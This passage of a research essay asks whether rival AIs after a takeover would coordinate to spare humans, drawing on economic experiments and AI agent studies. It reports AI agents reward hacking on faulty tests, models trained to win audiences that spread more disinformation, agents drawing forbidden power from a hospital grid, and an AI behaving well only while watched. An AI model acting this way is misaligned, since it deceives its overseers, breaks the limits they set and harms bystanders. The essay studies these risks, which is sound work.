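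A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* saw no clear reason why AIs should find it easier to coordinate with one another than with humans, or than humans do among themselves. Rapid growth makes coordination harder, because an AI that will be far stronger next year can't easily promise not to use its strength then. A weaker rival may therefore prefer to fight now. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that today's powers might likewise attack first if they thought a single project was about to take over the world. Punishing a violation also requires knowing who committed it, and an AI could try to make its attack look like someone else's.

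### The race for the stars

AIs that cared nothing for humans might still want to end the race, because racing can destroy much of what they are racing for. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how this could happen as a civilisation spreads between the stars. Colonists send out probes, which Hanson calls seeds. A seed that reaches an empty star system starts a colony, which grows and launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so whoever gets there first keeps it.

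If the number of colonies at the front of this expansion were growing, some colonies could trade part of that growth for speed, and their descendants would become the new front. This would continue until no growth was left to trade. However many seeds each colony launched, on average only one would survive to start another colony. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns whatever catches easily and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He assumes that colonists vary in what they want and that the race lasts a very long time. He doesn't address whether colonies could coordinate, leaving that question for later work.

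*Space races* contrasts Hanson's model with settlement over much longer distances. In Hanson's model the colonies are close together, so competition has many generations to act. A plan like Armstrong and Sandberg's, which sends probes straight to distant galaxies, uses limited resources and takes few generations. But this kind of plan is not the fastest possible, and competition within the civilisation might lead to a different one.

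If racing would destroy a tenth of everything within reach, each AI could gain 11% by agreeing not to race, whether or not it cared about humans. That is a much stronger reason to negotiate than a gain of a millionth. But the AIs could avoid this waste by agreeing only on how to divide up the stars, which wouldn't stop them from overheating Earth.

Such agreements work only between rivals who lose by racing, so Carlsmith's locust, which wants only to grow and consume, wouldn't join one. The other AIs would have to contain it by force or stop anyone from building it, though they might also be able to buy Earth from it. It might give up one planet in exchange for a large asteroid field, because it could then grow faster.

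### Reaching a deal in time

When the AIs reach an agreement matters more to humans than whether they ever do. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) describes a "crucial era" for coordination, which begins when competing groups can first travel to the stars. While the economy at home is still growing fast, a later and richer expedition can overtake anyone who leaves against the rules. Once growth and invention slow, nobody can catch colonists with a long lead or influence them with threats and rewards.

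AIs would have to agree to spare humans much sooner than they would have to agree about the stars. Hanson's 1998 model suggests that colonists who wanted to stay competitive wouldn't leave the solar system until growth at home had slowed. If AIs behaved this way, they would build a great deal near Earth first. If industry doubled every month, Earth would be too hot for humans to survive in about 14 months, possibly years before the AIs reached an agreement about the stars.

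One advantage of the early period is that the AIs would all still be within reach of each other. Each could watch its rivals' factories and attack any rival that broke the rules.

Greenblatt is optimistic that AIs would coordinate before a race boiled the oceans, but Tyre doubts that they would learn to in time. Greenblatt's view is most plausible if industry grows slowly. If industry doubled every year, the AIs would have about 14 years to negotiate, and they could test a small agreement before relying on a larger one. If it doubled every month, they might settle the terms in seconds but still need months to build the satellites and weapons that would make them credible.

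### More AIs, more chances

People who think humans would be safer with many AIs also depend on the AIs being able to make deals. Suppose each AI has an independent 10% chance of slight concern for humans. One dominant AI would have it 10% of the time. With ten AIs, the chance that at least one has it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The AI that cared could then compensate the other nine for sparing Earth. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers similar compensation, but from aliens and distant civilisations.

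An AI that cares slightly about humans could easily compensate the others for sparing them. Suppose the ten AIs have securely divided the 20 billion reachable galaxies into equal shares. An AI that gives human survival a weight of one in a million would give up as many as 2,000 of its 2 billion galaxies to save humans. If all ten waited a month, they would lose about one part in 66 billion of these galaxies, or less than a third of a galaxy in total.

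Ten AIs are better for humans than one AI only if the deal to leave humans alone works often enough. The table is based on the assumption that a dominant AI with slight concern would always spare humans.

| Chance that any one AI cares | Chance that at least one of ten cares | How often the deal must work for ten AIs to be safer than one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | More than about 10% of the time |
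| 10% | 65% | More than 15% of the time |
| 50% | 99.9% | More than 50% of the time |
| 85% | Almost 100% | More than 85% of the time |

The argument is therefore most useful to people who think any particular AI is unlikely to care. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figure of 85% has little to gain from extra chances of getting an AI that cares, and a lot to lose if negotiations fail.

The AIs' chances of caring are also unlikely to be independent, because developers train their models on similar text and with similar methods. If the ten AIs came from three companies, and each company's AIs all had the same motives, the chance that at least one cared would be 27%. The deal would then have to work more than 37% of the time. If all ten had the same motives, the chance would fall back to 10%, and humans would gain nothing from there being more AIs.

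More AIs also mean more chances that one of them hates humans. If each of the ten had an independent 4% chance of wanting everyone dead, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. The AI that cared about humans would then have to outbid that AI or defend people against it.

### Paying the others

To trade for Earth's safety, an AI must have something that the others can't take. If it gives humans a weight of one in a million, it would need to own at least about one 66,000th of the reachable galaxies to make up for everyone's loss from a month's delay. That share is small, but the AI's ownership of it has to be secure. During a race, rivals might put little value on a promise of galaxies that the AI hadn't reached and might never reach.

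The other nine AIs could also demand far more than they would really lose. If all nine have factories on Earth, each can ruin the deal by refusing to stop. If just one of the ten AIs kept doubling, it would take a little over three months to give off as much heat as all ten had before. So each of the nine has a reason to hold out for more. If each asked for 300 galaxies, the total would be 2,700. The AI that cared would give up no more than 2,000, so the deal would fail, even though a month's delay would lose each of the nine only about a thirtieth of a galaxy.

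Economists call this a holdout problem, and it often comes up when a developer needs to buy every house on a street. The AIs could reduce it by letting a majority bind everyone, or by giving all of Earth to the AI that cared about humans in exchange for something elsewhere. They would have to do this before most of them had built much on the planet, and they would still have to avoid blocking its sunlight. After that, the new owner would need only the same protection for its property that the other AIs wanted for theirs.

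An AI known to want to protect humans also invites threats. Another AI with no use for Earth might start building there only to be compensated for stopping, whereas a holdout demands compensation for giving up something it would have done anyway. The AI that cared could promise never to give in to threats and to compensate others only for real losses, but a rival could always claim that it had planned to use Earth. Hiding its concern would make the AI safer from threats, but then it couldn't openly offer compensation. Because its concern was slight, nobody could extort more than 2,000 galaxies from it, but that is a large reward for a threat that takes almost no effort to make.

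An AI that bought Earth from its rivals might not want what people want. A reader of Redwood Research's notes raised this doubt about deals with outsiders. Some outsiders might offer more for a humanity that was free and had a whole star system to live in. Others might prefer a perfect copy in storage to people who had spent millions of years developing in poor conditions, or might want humans only as objects of study. The reader put the chance that trade would lead to people straightforwardly surviving at less than 10%. An AI buying Earth could also choose storage, especially if storing everyone took far fewer resources than it would have to give up for a living planet.

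### Agreements that leave humans out

If none of the AIs cared about humans, they could negotiate an end to their race without considering humanity. One participant in the 2023 discussion compared the AIs to rival colonial powers, which made agreements of this kind. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments settled rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African government took part. The fourteen governments promised to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes", but set up no effective way to enforce that promise. It did very little to protect people in the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium then ran as his private property. He used forced labour to collect rubber, and historians think millions of people died.

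The comparison with the Congo is misleading in both directions. Leopold made a fortune from the people he mistreated, whereas AIs would gain at most about a billionth by letting humans die, so an AI with slight concern would meet much less resistance than anyone who tried to protect the Congolese. But the comparison also understates the danger to humans. Conquerors often kept people alive because they wanted workers, and AIs might have no use for human labour. People in the Congo would also have been much safer if the powers had forgotten about them, whereas humans on a planet full of AI-run factories would die unless somebody made an effort to save them.

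The agreement might cover humans if they owned property. Another participant in the 2023 discussion replied that AIs could trade with humans as well as with one another, particularly if the AIs thought like people or if humans had AI tools of their own. AIs that relied on secure property might also hesitate to rob humans, since the weaker AIs could be robbed next. But the AIs could respect only one another's property, as the colonial powers did. AIs and humans would be at least as easy to tell apart as colonizers and the people they colonized, and no AI would risk being counted as human.

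## What experiments show about competition and concern for others

Competition could stop an AI from sparing humans in three ways. The AI might have to give up more to spare them, so that it still cares about them but not enough to do it. It might see itself as less responsible for the harm, because rivals will do it anyway. Or training that rewards winning might remove its concern for humans.

Concern for others should return when competition ends if acting on it had only come to require too much sacrifice or become pointless, but it won't return if training has removed it. An experimenter can distinguish these three explanations by reducing what people must give up to help, by making one person's refusal enough to save the victim, or by testing people again after the competition ends.

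### Mice, money and repeated temptation

The best-known experiment on people is Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), run in Bonn. It used surplus laboratory mice that would have died unless a participant gave up money to save them. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Some then chose alone between €10 and a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and if a pair agreed, a mouse died.

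In Falk and Szech's experiment, 57 of 124 people (46%) took the €10 when deciding alone, and 26 of 36 sellers (72%) accepted €10 or less in the market, according to *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020). Falk and Szech also ran a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers. *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (The Local, 2013) reports that 76% of sellers accepted €10 or less in that market, and that the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10.

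Falk mostly blames diluted responsibility. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, he suggests that traders excuse themselves by thinking that someone else will buy or sell if they don't. But *Markets Tempt*, a web page that quotes the paper, reports that 22% of traders in the two-person market and 24% in the larger one never traded. In a separate test without a market, 27% refused even €50. Falk and Szech speculate that these people were following a rule. An AI like them would have much more than slight concern for humans.

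Bartling and colleagues found a flaw in the comparison: people who decided alone chose once, while the traders bargained ten times, and Falk and Szech counted sellers as willing if they accepted €10 or less at least once. The new experiment separately varied whether people traded in a market and how many rounds they had. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or let the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows the share of people willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less at least once.

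| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition had a large effect, while the market had no significant effect. Repetition matters partly because the chances of giving in add up over time. Someone with an independent 10% chance of giving in each round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds. An AI whose concern wavered would have the same problem even if it had no rivals.

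The result is weaker evidence about real competition because only two people bargained at a time, and either could save the donation by refusing. Bartling and colleagues say they haven't shown that markets are harmless.

### When someone else will do it

*Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) tested diluted responsibility much more directly. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades gave the buyer and seller several euros to share, but the last gave them only 20 cents.

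The experimenters varied how many trades each person could make. With a limit of three, the market could reach its maximum of 15 trades only if all ten people made three trades each, so anyone who traded less saved some vaccine. With no limit, one buyer and one seller could make all 15 trades, so trading less would probably save nothing.

| Most trades one person could make | Trades made, as a share of what purely selfish people would make | People who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
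|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 99% | 83% |

The profits and the harm were the same in the last two versions, so the jump can't be explained by people having to give up more money to hold back. Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether the few people who cared least had made all the extra trades. They formed groups of people with middling concern, and those groups traded almost as much. Even among people who had valued the donations more than most, 72% joined in the least profitable trades when there was no limit.

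In every version, participants still disapproved of such trades, rating them "somewhat socially inappropriate" or worse on average. Most of their concern returned when they next decided alone. Before the markets, people valued a €1.50 donation at about €1.42 on average. After the market with no limit, that value was about 20 cents lower, compared with 6.5 cents lower among people who had only repeated the individual choice. So the market may have caused a small lasting loss of concern, but most of its effect came from the situation people were in while trading.

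Competing AIs that were overheating Earth would be in a similar situation, since one AI stopping alone would save nobody. Like many of these traders, an AI that kept heating the planet might still care as much as before, and it would have good reason to protect people once its rivals agreed to stop.

People behave better in markets where their own choice prevents some harm. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) let firms either make a product cheaply and harm someone outside the market or spend more to reduce the harm. Many Swiss buyers and sellers kept choosing the less harmful product despite its higher price, and this generally held when market conditions changed. Bartling told the University of Zurich in an interview that the product's market share was about 50%.

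Even so, Ziegler and colleagues report that the Swiss buyers chose the responsible product 14 percentage points more often when deciding alone than in the market, although the difference wasn't significant in every analysis. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2014), a Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract on the same research, adds a comparison with China. People there showed as much concern as the Swiss outside the market, but the harmful product was significantly more common in the Chinese market than in the Swiss one. Testing an AI alone might similarly fail to predict how it would treat humans once it had rivals.

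The Swiss result is most encouraging for an AI that can protect people by itself, for example in shelters its rivals leave alone. It is less informative about an AI whose only option is to stop polluting while the others continue.

### Forty-five ways to ask the question

A single experiment's result may depend on details of its design, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to each design an online experiment with a competitive and a non-competitive version. They received 95 designs, selected 50 at random and ran the 45 that the teams completed, with 18,123 participants in all.

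Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by about 0.086 of a standard deviation. If behaviour is normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who competed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52% of the time.

The results also varied between designs. Four designs gave clear evidence that competition worsened behaviour, and one gave clear evidence that it improved it. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If the true effects are normally distributed, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of such designs.

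About half the teams measured cheating or deception. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10 pence for each. The competitive version added 70 pence for reporting more than a rival, so people could gain more by lying. In 19 other designs, the moral choice couldn't affect who won. For example, people competed for a £10 bonus and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

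If competition affected moral behaviour only by increasing what people give up to act morally, it should have had little effect in those 19 designs. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the two kinds of design differed, but they had too little data to rule out a modest difference. The study gives good reason to doubt that competition always ruins moral behaviour. However, its participants were strangers competing online for small sums, so it is a poor guide to a contest in which the loser might lose everything.

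### Models trained to win an audience

Experimenters can repeatedly train AI models on whatever wins and then measure what has changed, which they can't do with people. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. For each task, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the simulated people preferred.

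They used two training methods. One also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, and the table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with that method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
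| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou correctly describe this as a 188.6% increase, though that sounds more dramatic. Across both training methods, problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the other two, one for each method, Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training. The models became worse even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

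This is evidence that training on success can change how a model behaves, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. The training rewarded whatever the audience liked and never penalised a falsehood. A model trained to get high ratings with no rival might have changed in the same way. El and Zou also tested the models on the same kinds of task used in training, so the models may have learned a more persuasive style without becoming less truthful in general.

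With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often, up from 0.9% to 1.4%, but beat the original model's pitches in only 50.08% of contests. Harmful behavior can apparently become more common during training without giving the model much of an advantage. Slight concern for humans could disappear in the same way, as a side effect of training for something else.

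### Agents that copy one another's cheating

AIs can also behave worse in a group without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents could report the test or cheat by writing code to pass it, which their instructions forbade. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model.

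When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, the rate among agents that saw one was lower, but still 34%.

The agents were teammates, so rivalry can't explain this. Vaid also didn't change what an agent lost by being honest, so that can't explain it either. The closest of the three effects is diluted responsibility, although the agents seem to have reasoned more that the group allowed cheating than that someone else would cheat anyway. Vaid also suggested to agents working alone that cheating was allowed, by telling them in one sentence that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. The teammate's code may also have shown agents how to cheat, since an anonymous example raised cheating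 from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60.

Training can't have removed anything here, because the models' weights stayed fixed, and these are the numbers that store what a model has learned. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the bad influence therefore disappeared when the conversation ended. But it might become permanent if developers trained later models on records of accepted cheating, which Vaid leaves as an open problem.

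An AI that ignored humans and got away with it might similarly lead competitors that would have held back to do the same. Early warnings could help. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Even a perfect record over 84 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, an AI making 100 independent decisions would have a 97% chance of failing at least once.

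### Scarce power and a forbidden grid

The cheating in Vaid's study had no victim. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested something closer to the choice between winning and sparing humans. They put four copies of the same model into a simulated world where each lost one unit of power a turn and had to last 13 turns. The agents could draw on a shared battery or take ten units at a time from a grid that powered hospitals and homes. Their instructions forbade using the grid, on the grounds that it harmed people.

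Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations with 11 models, all much weaker than today's best, and varied how much power was available. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. Qwen-2.5-72B used it 19.7 times per simulation on average even when every agent began with enough power to survive, and 31.3 times when power was scarce. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models.

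Restraint requires a greater sacrifice when resources are scarce, so the behavior of the five models is consistent with the idea that concern can give way when the sacrifice becomes too great. But Qwen took power from hospitals when it had no need to, which would be a problem even in a dominant AI. Scarcity also didn't force the agents to choose between themselves and humans. With better coordination, all four could have survived without harming anyone by taking 2.5 units each from the shared battery. Instead, they almost never transferred power to one another, and agents that left the grid alone survived only about half the time.

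Qwen's behaviour was also easy to change without retraining. When agents in the simulation were told that they felt guilty after using the grid, Qwen's average fell from 31.3 uses to 6.9.

Because there were always four agents, these results can't show whether a model would have behaved better without rivals. Other simulations include more open conflict but don't fill this gap:

- In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents had little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and Google's Gemini models did so in half. The victim was a competitor, so the result tells us little about harmless bystanders.
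- *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) used repeated games in which acting morally conflicted with an agent's own interests. No model behaved morally throughout, and an opponent's bad behaviour often made a model's own behaviour worse. A higher price and a bad example could both have contributed.
- *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a case in which ruthlessness failed. A selfish agent attacked another selfish agent as its most dangerous competitor, and a coalition of moral agents later eliminated the attacker. The coalition was protecting agents that could help it, whereas humans might have nothing to offer.

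### How far these prices are from a billionth

Sparing humans might take a billionth of a dominant AI's resources, or a third of the resources of an AI competing with others. For a person who expects to earn €2 million in a lifetime, those shares would be a fifth of a cent and about €670,000. The €10 in Falk and Szech's experiment is 5,000 times the smaller amount and about 1/67,000 of the larger.

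Someone who let a mouse die for €10 might well refuse to do it for a fifth of a cent. So even the people who behaved worst in the experiment could have enough concern to spare a mouse if they were in a dominant AI's position. Someone who refused €50 might also accept €670,000, so their refusal doesn't show that their concern would survive a race. People may not think of €10 as a share of their lifetime earnings, but an AI planning to divide up galaxies probably would think in shares.

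A more direct test would give an AI agent a million units of some resource and let it use one unit to protect a bystander. Experimenters could run the test without rivals, then with rivals that couldn't undo the protection, and finally with rivals that would harm the bystander anyway. They could also raise the amount needed for protection from one unit to 300,000. They could then train the agent on its score and repeat the version without rivals to see whether it had lost its concern or had only needed too many units to act on it.

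Even a perfect score, like chatbots' answers about the value of human lives, would be limited evidence about a far more capable AI with real resources to lose. The agent might also behave well only because it suspected that its developers were watching, and it would no longer have that reason to spare anyone after a takeover.
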